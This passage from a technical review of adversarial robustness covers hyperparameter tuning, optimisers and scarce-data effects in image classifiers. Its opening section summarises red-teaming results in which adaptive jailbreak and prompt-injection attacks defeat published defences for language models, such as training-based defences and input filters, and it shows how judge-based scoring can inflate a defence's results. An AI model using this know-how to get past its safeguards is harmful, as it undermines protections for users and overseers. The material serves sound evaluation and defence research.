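Evaluators of language models have often relied on weaker tests than these, such as fixed lists of old jailbreaks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that a model reads, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task). Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

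Three of the defences relied on training against attacks. Meta SecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed test, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. They succeeded in every case tried against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The most resistant of four filters that screen text for attacks still let 71% of them through. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, the people collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The twelve defences faced different tests, so the figures can't be used to rank them.

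An attack success rate of 100% against a trained model doesn't show that the training did harm. The untreated model may also be at 100%, in which case the success rate can't show whether training made the model easier or harder to attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest measuring the attacker's effort instead. They count the arithmetic operations an attack needs to reach a 50% success rate, including those used by the target model and by any model that helps the attacker. In one of their tests, an attack had almost the same final success rate on a small and a larger Qwen2.5 model, 99% and 94%, but needed 2.8 times as much computation to reach 50% on the larger one. A larger model uses more computation per query, so some of that difference may not reflect greater resistance. This problem mostly disappears when the treated and untreated models are the same size and give answers of similar length.

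Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that robustness is harder to define for language models than for image classifiers. With an image classifier, the evaluator can limit the change to each pixel and check the label. A jailbreak can be any text, and it succeeds if the answer is harmful, which people may disagree about. Evaluators usually leave that decision to another language model. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even when its content is harmless. An attack that fools the target may also fool the judge. If a defence filters answers with the same model that later serves as the judge, it gets a perfect score because the filter has already removed every answer the judge would label harmful.

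A language model that refuses every request is safe but useless, like a classifier that gives every image the same label. Language models therefore need an equivalent of clean accuracy, but no single test covers everything people use a general-purpose model for. At a minimum, evaluators can count how often the model refuses harmless requests and compare its scores on ordinary tasks before and after training. Companies may also update a model without notice, so evaluators can end up comparing results from different systems.

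Rando and colleagues discuss the opposing view that jailbreaks could be the simpler problem, because the developer only has to prevent certain behaviour in every context, whereas a classifier must give each label in the right context. Even if the goal is simpler, a test still depends on recognising the behaviour reliably, which is why Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

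### Signs that a measured gain is false

The first five signs come from Athalye and colleagues and apply mainly to image classifiers. Their absence proves little, because the noise defence that made models worse showed none of them.

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step attack.
- An attack without access to the model's gradients does better than one with full access.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.
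- Random changes within the budget fool the model where a gradient attack fails.
- A much larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.
- Accuracy under attack drops sharply when the evaluator rescales the logits or, for a model with random parts, averages the gradient over many passes.
- The gain is large against the attack used in training and small against others.
- The gain is no larger than the difference between two runs with different seeds.
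- The attack success rate has fallen, but robust accuracy has not risen.
- A language model refuses more harmless requests than before, or its defence includes the judge that scores it.

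## Tuning the ordinary training settings

Every training run, adversarial or not, needs a learning rate, weight decay, batch size, momentum and optimiser. Pang and colleagues compared 21 published implementations of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and found three different weight decays, batch sizes from 32 to 256, and training lengths from 30 to 300 epochs (passes through the training data). Differences like these can change robust accuracy by more than the choice of method does.

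### How the settings shape the learned function

Let the margin $m(x)$ be the logit of the right class minus the highest logit of any other class. The model is right as long as the margin is positive. For small per-pixel budgets, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, use the approximation that an input is safe when

$$m(x) > \epsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x m(x)\rVert_1$$

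The right-hand side is the total amount the attacker can move the margin by changing every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction. It is small when the margin changes slowly around the input. Shrinking all the logits by the same factor shrinks both sides equally and does not improve robustness, so training has to increase the margin relative to its slope.

The learning rate $\eta$ affects which function the model learns. Suppose the loss has a minimum whose curvature in some direction of weight space is $\sigma$. One step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by $1-\eta\sigma$. If $\eta\sigma$ is above 2, each step overshoots and lands further from the minimum, so training can't settle there. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore rules out minima with a curvature above 20, while a rate of 0.001 allows curvatures up to 2,000. With small random batches,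 the rule holds only approximately.

Flatness in the weights tends to bring smoothness in the inputs, because the first layer multiplies one by the other. If that layer computes $u = wx$, then

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w^2} = x^2 L''(u), \qquad \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x^2} = w^2 L''(u)$$

The curvature of the loss in the weights $w$ and its curvature in the input $x$ both contain the factor $L''(u)$, so a minimum that is flat in $w$ is usually smooth in $x$ too, unless the weights are very large. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, checked this on 100 CIFAR-10 images and found that the curvature in $x$ rose as they lowered the learning rate.

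The effects of the other settings are partly tied to the learning rate. A larger batch averages out more of the noise in the gradient, so raising the batch size $B$ resembles lowering the learning rate $\eta$, and the ratio $\eta/B$ is a better guide than either number alone. Momentum $\mu$ adds up past gradients. When they keep pointing the same way, this lengthens the step by a factor of $1/(1-\mu)$, which is 10 at $\mu = 0.9$ and 100 at $\mu = 0.99$. Weight decay $\lambda$ shrinks the weights by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ at each step, so its effect also depends on the learning rate.

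### A small change in weight decay can outweigh a new method

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises the model for answering differently on the clean and attacked versions of an image. Its developers used a weight decay of 0.0002. Pang and colleagues trained the same large network, WRN-34-10, with ordinary PGD training and with TRADES, at that weight decay and at 0.0005. Their robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack with a budget of 8, were:

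| Weight decay | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.0005 | 52.2% | 53.8% |

At equal weight decay, TRADES is better than PGD training by about two points. Raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 adds about three points with either method. Comparing TRADES at 0.0002 with PGD training at 0.0005 would therefore make TRADES look slightly worse, but only because its weight decay had not been tuned.

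A weight decay of 0.0001, which several published methods use, lowers robust accuracy even more. Under ten-step PGD, robust accuracy was 49.5%, compared with 56.6% at 0.0005. Under AutoAttack the gap was smaller, 46.4% against 52.2%. Clean accuracy hardly changed (85.9% and 86.1%), so a developer who tunes on clean accuracy would not notice the problem. Models with low weight decay also begin to lose robust accuracy earlier in training, but that doesn't explain the whole gap, because the higher weight decay still gave better results when Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate early, before that loss began. It also gave better results on a larger network and with two forms of adversarial training that need less compute, although there the gain was only 1 to 1.4 points.

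Batch size mattered about as much as weight decay, but only when the learning rate stayed fixed. On WRN-34-10, going from 128 to 512 images per batch reduced robust accuracy under PGD from 56.6% to 50.2%. Multiplying the learning rate by four as well, which restores the ratio $\eta/B$, raised it to 55.5%. A batch of 64 was worse than 128, so a higher ratio isn't always better.

Other adjustments did much less. Label smoothing trains the model toward, say, 90% confidence in the right class instead of 100%. The best amount of smoothing raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a smaller network, ResNet-18, from 48.5% to 49.2%. Label smoothing can mask gradients, so Pang and colleagues recommend extra care in testing models trained with it. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training changed ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy by less than half a point.

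Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) found the same sensitivity by accident when they tried to reproduce the published TRADES model in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. The published model had 55.3% robust accuracy under their attack. With their own settings they got 50.8%, and slightly higher clean accuracy. They later reached 54.1% by returning to the original settings and keeping the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out data.

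In all of these cases, poor settings reduced the robustness gained from adversarial training but did not eliminate it. The lowest accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.0%, from one of the forms of adversarial training that need less compute, at a weight decay of 0.0002. Networks with standard training score close to zero.

### Choosing an optimiser

Differences in weight decay may also explain part of why AdamW scored six points below SGD with momentum in Pang and colleagues' comparison of optimisers. They used a learning rate of 0.1 for SGD and 0.0001 for AdamW. If they left the weight decay at their default of 0.0005, it shrank the weights by at most 0.00000005 of their size at each AdamW step. Over the roughly 43,000 steps of the run, that adds up to about 0.2%, which is almost no weight decay. A fairer test would tune the learning rate and weight decay separately for each optimiser.

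There is still some reason to expect optimisers to differ in robustness. Adam and AdamW give every weight its own step size, based on that weight's recent gradients, while SGD uses one rate for all. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes a constructed learning problem in which SGD's solution is provably more robust than that of such adaptive optimisers. In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) compared real networks trained without adversarial training and found that the optimisers differed little in clean accuracy but much more in robustness.

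Yan and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with adversarially trained networks and added Muon, a newer optimiser. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, at the best checkpoint. The first three networks are convolutional and the last two are vision transformers.

| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 45.8% | 39.6% | 43.9% |
| WRN-34-10 | 44.1% | 42.5% | 46.7% |
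| WRN-34-20 | 41.1% | 42.6% | 46.6% |
| ViT-B | 31.0% | 12.1% | 30.4% |
| ViT-L | 34.3% | 12.9% | 31.8% |

On the smallest network, the gap between SGD and AdamW is again about six points. It shrinks on WRN-34-10 and reverses on WRN-34-20. The transformers almost failed to train with AdamW. ViT-B reached only 17.9% clean accuracy, where random guessing would give 10%.

Muon rescales each update so that it can't stretch any direction by more than a factor of about 1. Combined with weight decay $\lambda$, this prevents any weight matrix from amplifying a change in its input by more than a factor of about $1/\lambda$, unless the matrix started out larger. The weight decay used here is 0.0005, which gives a limit of about 2,000 per layer. That is far too loose to guarantee robustness, and Yan and colleagues don't claim that it does.

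Muon's lead on the wide networks also looks weaker next to older results. Pang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 using SGD with a weight decay of 0.0005 and got 52.2% under AutoAttack, eight points above the SGD result in the table and more than five above Muon's. The two groups trained and tested with different attacks, but AutoAttack is the stricter test. The SGD runs in the newer study were probably poorly tuned. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, SGD scored 22.2%, Muon 19.0% and AdamW 7.6%. Yan and colleagues attribute Muon's result there partly to limited tuning.

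### Separate settings for the clean and adversarial phases

Developers often save time by training on clean data first and switching to adversarial examples later. In *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) asked whether the two phases should use the same learning rate, momentum and batch size. They trained networks on three image datasets in 19,208 configurations, which took about 50,000 GPU hours.

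Using separate settings for the clean and adversarial phases reduced adversarial error by up to 43% in relative terms, which would lower an error of 60% to about 34%. This was the most favourable case, in which the developer has already finished the clean phase with settings that may be poorly suited to the adversarial phase. When Mendes and colleagues compared the best configuration with shared settings to the best with separate ones, error fell by an average of only 5%, which would lower 60% to 57%. Separate settings also increased the search space from 320 configurations to 2,560.

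A full separate search is hard to justify for a small project. Such a project could instead follow the ten configurations that gained most, which tended to use lower learning rates and smaller batches in the adversarial phase. The network has learned the task by then and needs smaller corrections. Mendes and colleagues tried only two values of each shared setting, so a finer search might find larger gains.

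The results from Mendes and colleagues concern shortfall, since both sides of each comparison include an adversarial phase. Testing for harm would require runs that never switch to attacked data. The public dataset contains such runs, but this analysis excludes them.

### When the attacker cannot see the model

The experiments so far assume an attacker with full access, but many real attackers have less. In a transfer attack, they train their own models, attack those, and send the resulting images to the target. In a query attack, they send altered images to the target and use its outputs to improve the next attempt. Zimmer and Karame found that the learning rate that best defends against one of these attacks is close to the worst for the other.

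Their argument for query attacks rests on a lower bound for the change an attacker needs. If the loss has to rise by $c$, and its gradient and curvature at the input are $g$ and $\sigma$, the change $\delta$ must satisfy

$$\lVert\delta\rVert \;\ge\; \frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert} - \frac{2\sigma c^2}{\lVert g\rVert^3}$$

With $c=1$ and $\lVert g\rVert=2$, raising the curvature from 0 to 1 reduces the guaranteed distance from 0.5 to 0.25. A high learning rate leads to lower curvature, so the attacker should need larger changes and more queries to find them.

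Transfer attacks work when the target's gradients point the same way as those of the attacker's own models. Zimmer and Karame trained a reference model at a learning rate of 0.1 and compared its gradients with those of other models. The typical cosine similarity was about 0.25 at high learning rates and fell towards zero at low ones, where the reference model's gradients were almost useless for predicting the target's.

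They also present a formal bound on the chance that an attack transfers. The target's part of it is

$$\frac{\xi}{L_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{(1+S)/2}\right) - \sigma\epsilon^2}$$

where $\xi$ is the target's average loss, $L_{\min}$ is the smallest loss it gives to any wrong label, $B$ limits the size of its gradients, and $S$ is the gradient similarity. Lower similarity makes the denominator larger and the bound smaller, as they argue. But higher curvature $\sigma$ makes the denominator smaller and the bound larger. Their claim that a less smooth target lowers the bound therefore holds only if similarity falls by enough to compensate. The measured gradients are better support for the claim than the formula is.

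The main experiments used ResNet-18 networks with standard training on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8. The transfer attack drew on ten models trained with default settings. The query attack was Square Attack with 500 queries per image. For a single network, the results were:

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Under transfer attack | Under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
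| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |

Tuning had the largest effects on groups of three networks that average their outputs, with each network trained on a different third of the data. In the best cases, lowering the learning rate raised accuracy under transfer attack from 2% to 66%, and raising the learning rate improved accuracy under query attack from 20% to 48%. Part of the gain under query attack may come from the models being more accurate overall, because clean accuracy also rose from 75% to 92%. The pattern was the same on ImageNet, but the best accuracy under transfer attack was only 21% and came with a 13-point drop in clean accuracy.

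Lower weight decay and larger batches also helped against transfer attacks, as expected from the smoothness argument. Momentum fit that argument less well, since changing it made little difference to robustness against query attacks until it reached 0.99, where both clean and robust accuracy fell.

Zimmer and Karame then searched all four settings together for the best compromise, trying 100 combinations for each way of arranging the networks. For a single network, the best settings reached 51% under transfer attack and 30% under query attack, with 87% clean accuracy. They kept a high learning rate of 0.13 but combined it with a batch size of 1,024 and a very low weight decay. For a group of five networks, the best settings were a learning rate of 0.0017, a batch size of 32 and a high weight decay. Both recipes put $\eta/B$ and $\eta\lambda$ well below their default values, although the individual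 settings look like opposites.

Adversarial training still did much better than tuning. Published adversarially trained models had 69% accuracy under the transfer attack and 68% under the query attack, with 86% clean accuracy. They were 21 points ahead of the tuned models on average across both attacks and all four arrangements. But tuning takes less compute. The tuned models finished training in 41 epochs on average, while adversarial training can take 40 GPU hours per model.

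The tuned models' resistance to transfer attacks may also be fragile, because every model the attacker used had default settings. An attacker who suspected that the target was trained with a low learning rate could train some models the same way, and those models' gradients might match the target's better. Zimmer and Karame didn't test this, and they ran no attacks with full access to the target model.

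These results show how much tuning can change the robustness of the baseline model in a comparison. Adversarial training appears to add 69 points under transfer attack when compared with a default network, but only 18 when compared with the tuned one. The results don't show that adversarial training does harm or falls short, because the tuned networks never saw an attack during training. The baseline's robustness also depends on when training stops. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) adapted image models to a new task without adversarial training, and robust accuracy rose to about 25% early on before falling to about 10%.

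### Can bad settings make adversarial training worse than nothing?

There are few published cases in which poor settings alone made an adversarially trained model less robust than an untreated one, and the clearest is weak evidence. The waterbird experiment showed harm, but poor settings weren't the cause, because the researchers had tuned those models carefully.

In the clearest case, Grosse and colleagues (2016) trained small networks to recognise malicious Android apps (*Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*). Their attack added up to 20 harmless features to a malicious app, such as extra permissions, until the network classified it as safe. They then trained the networks for one more epoch with some of these disguised apps included. For one network, the attack success rate was 73% before this extra training, 67% after training with 100 disguised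 apps, and 79% after training with 250.

This matches the pattern of harm that tuning undoes, because the same method helped at one setting and hurt at another. But the rise of six points could be chance. Elsewhere in the same paper, an untreated network with the same design and the same share of malware in training has an attack success rate of 63%, which differs by ten points from the rate for the untreated network here. In another network, trained on a higher share of malware, 250 disguised apps slightly reduced the success rate. Grosse and colleagues also used a fixed set of attacks instead of generating new ones as the model changed, and they chose the other settings from experience without searching.

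The review *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) cites another possible case, in which training on one-step attacks could lower robustness while training on a more precise attack raised it. The cause there was the choice of attack, not the ordinary training settings.

The list is short partly because robust accuracy on the usual image benchmarks has little room to fall. Under a strong attack with full access to the model, an undefended CIFAR-10 network scores below the 10% it would get by always giving the same answer. Even the transformer that reached only 12.1% with AdamW would probably have higher robust accuracy than an undefended one, although it is too inaccurate to be useful. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019), two training recipes that used a five-step attack produced models with about 0% accuracy under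 a 2,000-step attack. Adversarial training had given these models almost no robustness to that attack, but an undefended model could hardly have done worse.

Adversarial training is more likely to reduce robustness when the model already has some without it. In *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) measured the robust accuracy of networks trained without adversarial training as 17.6% on handwritten digits and 0.4% on photographs of house numbers. They then trained each network adversarially with 50 combinations of perturbation budget and share of attacked images, ten times each. Robust accuracy rose with both settings up to a point and then dropped sharply, because the networks were too small to fit such strong attacks. A network that gave every image the same answer would score about 10% on handwritten digits, which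 is worse than the 17.6% without adversarial training, but on house numbers it would still score higher than the original 0.4%.

The other reason is that studies of tuning usually leave out the untreated model. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence of how often bad settings do harm in practice, especially on tasks like malware detection, where attackers face tighter limits.

### What to tune first

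The evidence, mostly from CIFAR-10, suggests the following order for an image classifier. Pang and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other datasets.

1. Set aside validation images and attack them with ten-step PGD at the intended budget. Choose settings by robust accuracy, with a minimum for clean accuracy. On house numbers, Duesterwald and colleagues' most robust model had 40.0% robust and 70.9% clean accuracy. Allowing a loss of at most 14 points of clean accuracy gave 38.3% and 85.6%, which most users would prefer.
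2. Start with SGD and a momentum of 0.9. If the project needs another optimiser, search for its learning rate and weight decay from scratch.
3. Tune the learning rate and weight decay together, since they act partly through their product. Include 0.0005 among the weight decays.
4. Leave the batch size at 128 if possible. If it has to change, change the learning rate by the same factor.
5. If the adversarial phase starts from a model trained on clean data, try a lower learning rate there before searching more widely.
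6. Try label smoothing and similar refinements last, and only with enough repeated runs to detect a gain of half a point.

The best few models should then be tested with AutoAttack on the validation images, because PGD can miss real differences between them. When Pang and colleagues tried a training method that weakens the attack on some images, one version lost only 0.4 points under ten-step PGD but 2.5 under AutoAttack.

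In Duesterwald and colleagues' experiments, three search methods came close to their best results after about 50 trials. The searches covered only two settings, so a search over more may need more trials. Random search did best with only a few trials, while a method that uses earlier results to pick the next trial did best after more.

One 100-epoch run of WRN-34-20 took Yan and colleagues about 52 hours, so fifty trials would take more than three months on a single graphics card. Training with a five-step attack during the search, instead of their ten-step one, would save almost half of that time. Mendes and colleagues found that five-step results usually predicted well which settings would do best with a twenty-step attack, with correlations above 80% and mostly above 90%. One-step attacks were less reliable, with correlations as low as 53% at large budgets. Searching on a smaller network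 also saves time. The best weight decay was the same on both network sizes that Pang and colleagues tested, but the ranking of optimisers changed with size in Yan and colleagues' results.

The untreated model takes far less compute to tune. Standard training needs one gradient computation per batch, while training with a ten-step attack needs eleven, so fifty trials of the untreated model would add only about 9% to the 2,600 hours.

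## Checking that there is enough data

When training data is scarce, adversarial training can leave even a carefully tuned model less robust than standard training would. The clearest evidence is the waterbird experiment by Clarysse and colleagues, which the first section used as its example of harm. The harm depends on the kind of attack as well as the amount of data.

### Attacks on the feature that carries the class

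Clarysse and colleagues call an attack directed when it concentrates the perturbation budget on the feature that identifies the class. More exactly, a directed attack makes nearly the same change against any reasonably accurate model as it would against a perfect one. Examples include a sticker that covers part of the word on a stop sign and a slow shutter that blurs a flying bird. People still recognise both objects, but the picture holds less of the information that identifies them. The usual attack that changes every pixel slightly is not directed. It exploits irrelevant patterns that one particular model has picked up, and the object looks the same as before.

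### A linear model in which adversarial training always hurts

Suppose each input consists of $d$ numbers. The first is the signal, which is $+r/2$ for one class and $-r/2$ for the other. The remaining $d-1$ are noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, unrelated to the class. The attacker may change only the signal, and by less than $r/2$, so the attack never changes the signal's sign or the correct class. A classifier that uses only the sign of the first number would therefore make no mistakes, with or without an attack.

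The developer has $n$ examples and trains a linear classifier until it separates the two classes with the largest possible margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Gradient descent on the usual loss reaches this classifier if it runs long enough. Clarysse and colleagues prove that if $n < d-1$, robust error rises steadily as the training budget increases from zero, so any amount of adversarial training makes the classifier less robust.

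The reason is that with so few examples, some combination of the noise numbers always separates the training data by luck. Call the margin available from noise alone $\gamma$. The attack used in training moves every example towards the true boundary, so the signal offers a margin of only $r/2-\epsilon_{\text{train}}$. The noise still offers $\gamma$, because the attacker never touches it. The classifier with the largest total margin weights the two in proportion to what each offers:

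$$\text{weight on signal} : \text{weight on noise} \;=\; \left(\tfrac{r}{2}-\epsilon_{\text{train}}\right) : \gamma$$

A larger training budget therefore makes the classifier rely more on noise, which is useless on new inputs. Its robust error is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\left(\tfrac{r}{2}-\epsilon_{\text{train}}\right)\left(\tfrac{r}{2}-\epsilon_{\text{test}}\right)}{\sigma\gamma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

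Take 1,000 dimensions, a separation $r$ of 12, noise of size 1 and a budget of 4.5 in both training and testing. The margin $\gamma$ is random but close to $\sqrt{(d-1)/n}$, which is 4.47 for 50 examples. Standard training weights signal and noise 6 to 4.47, and the fraction in the formula is $6\times1.5/4.47 = 2.01$. Adversarial training weights them 1.5 to 4.47, and the fraction falls to $1.5\times1.5/4.47 = 0.50$. The same calculation for other sample sizes gives these robust errors:

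| Training examples | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 41% |
| 50 | 2% | 31% |
| 200 | 0.003% | 16% |

These figures are approximate because $\gamma$ varies from one dataset to the next. For 50 examples, it lies between about 3.1 and 5.9 with 95% probability. Adversarial training raises robust error from 0.2% to 23% at the low end and from 6% to 35% at the high end, so the harm is large either way. More data helps because a chance combination of noise has to separate more examples, which makes $\gamma$ smaller. With 10 examples, the gap between the two methods is smaller than with 50, but only because standard training also does badly.

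Clarysse and colleagues explain the harm as a bad trade, in which susceptibility falls but standard error (the error on unattacked inputs) rises by more. That fits another setting they used, with a separation of 6 and a budget of 2.5. It doesn't fit the example above. Their formulas give the following changes for 50 examples, from standard to adversarial training:

| | Separation 12, budget 4.5 | Separation 6, budget 2.5 |
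|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0% to 2% | 2% to 37% |
| Susceptibility | 2% to 31% | 37% to 21% |
| Robust error | 2% to 31% | 37% to 48% |

When the classes are far apart, adversarial training makes the classifier less robust but barely lowers its clean accuracy. A developer who measured only clean accuracy would see a two-point drop and miss the larger loss of robustness.

### The same harm in photographs

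For the waterbird experiments, the researchers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto random backgrounds. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so even the smallest training sets in the comparison of sample sizes gave a standard error below 10% with standard training. With the lighting attack, which brightens or darkens only the bird, adversarial training increased robust error when there were fewer than about 200 training images and reduced it when there were more. With an attack that adds motion blur to the bird, adversarial training increased robust error with 20 images but reduced it with 50. The number of images needed evidently depends on the attack.

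On CIFAR-10, the attacker could black out any 2-by-2-pixel square in a 32-by-32 image. Clarysse and colleagues trained four kinds of network on 500 images, 1% of the usual training set, and tested every possible position of the square. Each cell gives the percentage after standard training and then after adversarial training.

| Network | Standard error | Susceptibility | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
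| ResNet34 | 44 to 52 | 50 to 40 | 64 to 66 |
| ResNet50 | 45 to 53 | 47 to 45 | 62 to 68 |
| VGG11 | 40 to 48 | 43 to 34 | 55 to 63 |
| VGG16 | 41 to 50 | 48 to 42 | 60 to 65 |

In every row, susceptibility fell, but standard error and robust error rose. For ResNet34 and VGG11, susceptibility fell by slightly more than standard error rose, but robust error still went up because part of that fall came from images the network got wrong anyway. A more thorough attack during training, which tried more positions for the square, made the results worse because standard error rose by more than the further fall in susceptibility.

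A third experiment lets us look at the mechanism. The researchers trained a linear classifier to distinguish two hand poses in 300 near-infrared images, with an attacker who could black out part of the picture. Because the classifier is linear, its weights can be viewed as an image. As the linear model predicts, the adversarially trained classifier put more weight on the background and had higher robust error.

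### How far tuning could explain the result

Clarysse and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for robust error. They also tried early stopping, which keeps the version of the model with the lowest robust error on held-out data. With 20 waterbird images and the lighting attack, early stopping narrowed the gap, but robust error was still higher with adversarial training (33.5%) than without it (29.1%).

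The tuning on CIFAR-10 is less convincing. The four networks with standard training ended up with different settings, with weight decays from 0.01 to 0.03. All four adversarially trained networks had the same learning rate and a weight decay of 0.0001, so the search for their settings may have been coarser. Every run also used the same 500 images, so the results don't show how much the difference would vary with other images. Better settings might erase the two-point difference for ResNet34, but they probably wouldn't erase the eight-point difference for VGG11. The theorem doesn't depend on a search for settings.

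Heavy weight decay wouldn't fix the linear model either. It turns the classifier into roughly the average of the attacked training examples, each multiplied by its label of $+1$ or $-1$. In the example with 50 inputs, that average has a signal part of 1.5 and a noise part of about 4.5, nearly the same mixture as before.

Regularisation (any technique that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely) does help in a related problem. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained linear classifiers on 1,000 examples with 8,000 dimensions. Both standard and robust error were lower when a penalty on large weights, or early stopping, kept the classifier from reaching the largest possible margin, even though there were no incorrect labels to overfit.

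Donhauser and colleagues suspect that a classifier has to use too many features to reach the largest margin. In high dimensions, the training examples have little in common, so keeping all of them far from the boundary requires some weight on almost every input. This helps an attacker who can make small changes to all the inputs. A penalised classifier can have a small margin on a few awkward examples and put most of its weight on the inputs that matter. In one experiment, randomly flipping some of the training labels lowered the robust error of an unpenalised classifier, because the wrong labels made the largest-margin solution impossible. The best penalty still worked better, and the researchers don't recommend adding wrong labels.

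These results concern shortfall, because both models in the comparison were adversarially trained and one was better regularised. Clarysse and colleagues compared adversarial training with standard training and found harm that regularisation only partly reduced. The attacks are also nearly opposite. Donhauser and colleagues used attacks that could change only the irrelevant inputs, whereas a directed attack changes only the relevant one.

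### Why imperceptible attacks behave differently

Clarysse and colleagues repeated the waterbird experiment with small changes to every pixel and tested the networks with AutoAttack. When the attacker could change each pixel by at most 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, networks with standard training had a robust error of 100%, and adversarial training lowered it. Adversarial training also helped against an attack that limited the overall size of the change, even with 20 training images. In both cases, adversarial training raised standard error but lowered susceptibility by more.

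The linear example shows why. Suppose the attacker may change all 1,000 numbers by 0.1 each, which takes 0.1 off the signal's margin of 6. A typical lucky combination spreads its weight over all 999 noise numbers, so the small changes add up to take about 2.5 off its margin of 4.47. Training on this attack therefore makes the noise look less useful and pushes the classifier towards the signal, whereas training on a directed attack pushes it towards the noise.

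So the result has little bearing on the standard image benchmarks, where budgets are small and the attack covers every pixel. It matters for a project with a few dozen or a few hundred images and an attacker who uses stickers, lighting or blur. However, whether an attack is visible doesn't fully determine whether the result applies. The theorem also covers an attacker with a limit on the total change summed over all inputs, because such an attacker does best against a reasonably good classifier by using the whole budget to change the signal.

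### Lost clean accuracy

Scarce data also has a milder effect, which occurs with ordinary attacks too. Raghunathan and colleagues constructed a problem in which adversarial training reduces clean accuracy even though a perfectly accurate and robust solution exists. Nearly all the inputs are whole numbers, and their targets equal the inputs. The few remaining inputs lie slightly to one side of a whole number, and their target is the nearest whole number. The true function is a staircase, but a straight line fits nearly all the data.

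With 40 examples, standard training finds the straight line, which also works for whole numbers missing from the training data. Adversarial training has to keep the function flat around each training example, so it produces a staircase that fits the steps it has seen and fits the others badly. Random augmentation with the same altered inputs had a similar effect. With 25,000 examples, every step is in the data, and adversarial training gives lower error than standard training. The researchers tuned the regularisation separately for each method and sample size, so poor settings don't explain adversarial training's disadvantage with 40 examples.

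Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, show how one extra training point can do this even when its label is correct. Suppose the target depends on two inputs with true weights 1 and 0, and the original data contains no information about either. If the developer picks the smallest weights that fit, standard training gives 0 and 0. Now add one point where both inputs are 1 and the target is 1. The smallest weights that fit become ½ and ½. The first weight is closer to the truth, but the second was right before and is now wrong. If the two inputs have average squares $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the expected squared error changes as follows:

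$$\lambda_1 \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}{4}$$

The extra point therefore increases the error whenever $\lambda_2 > 3\lambda_1$, which means the input with the spoiled weight varies much more than the other. The researchers prove that extra points of this kind can't increase the error if all inputs vary equally and independently.

Raghunathan and colleagues trained on between a fortieth and all of the CIFAR-10 training images, with budgets of 1 to 4. The difference in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training shrank as they used more data, and they infer that enough data would remove it. This is an extrapolation, since CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images and the difference is still about eight points at the usual budget of 8.

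Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had instead found, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, that adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when data was scarce, particularly on handwritten digits, but reduced it when data was plentiful. Raghunathan and colleagues traced the loss on digits to slow training. With a different choice of random starting weights (Xavier initialisation), the adversarially trained network converged faster and lost no clean accuracy at the same level of robustness. Standard training worked equally well from either starting point, so the loss in this case came from a bad setting that affected only adversarial training, rather than from robustness itself.

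### Using unlabelled data

Labels are often the expensive part of a dataset, and robust training can make use of inputs without them. The usual method is robust self-training:

1. Train a model on the labelled data with standard training.
2. Use it to label a large collection of unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a new model adversarially on both sets.

The first model only has to be accurate, because nobody attacks it. Several groups had this idea independently in 2019. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, studied a theoretical problem in which robust learning was known to need far more labels than standard learning. They proved that with enough unlabelled data, robust learning needs about as many labels as standard learning. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) asked the same question in *Are Labels Required for Improving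 Adversarial Robustness?* and proposed a similar method.

The 2020 paper by Raghunathan and colleagues gives results for CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra unlabelled images, a budget of 8 and a twenty-step attack:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
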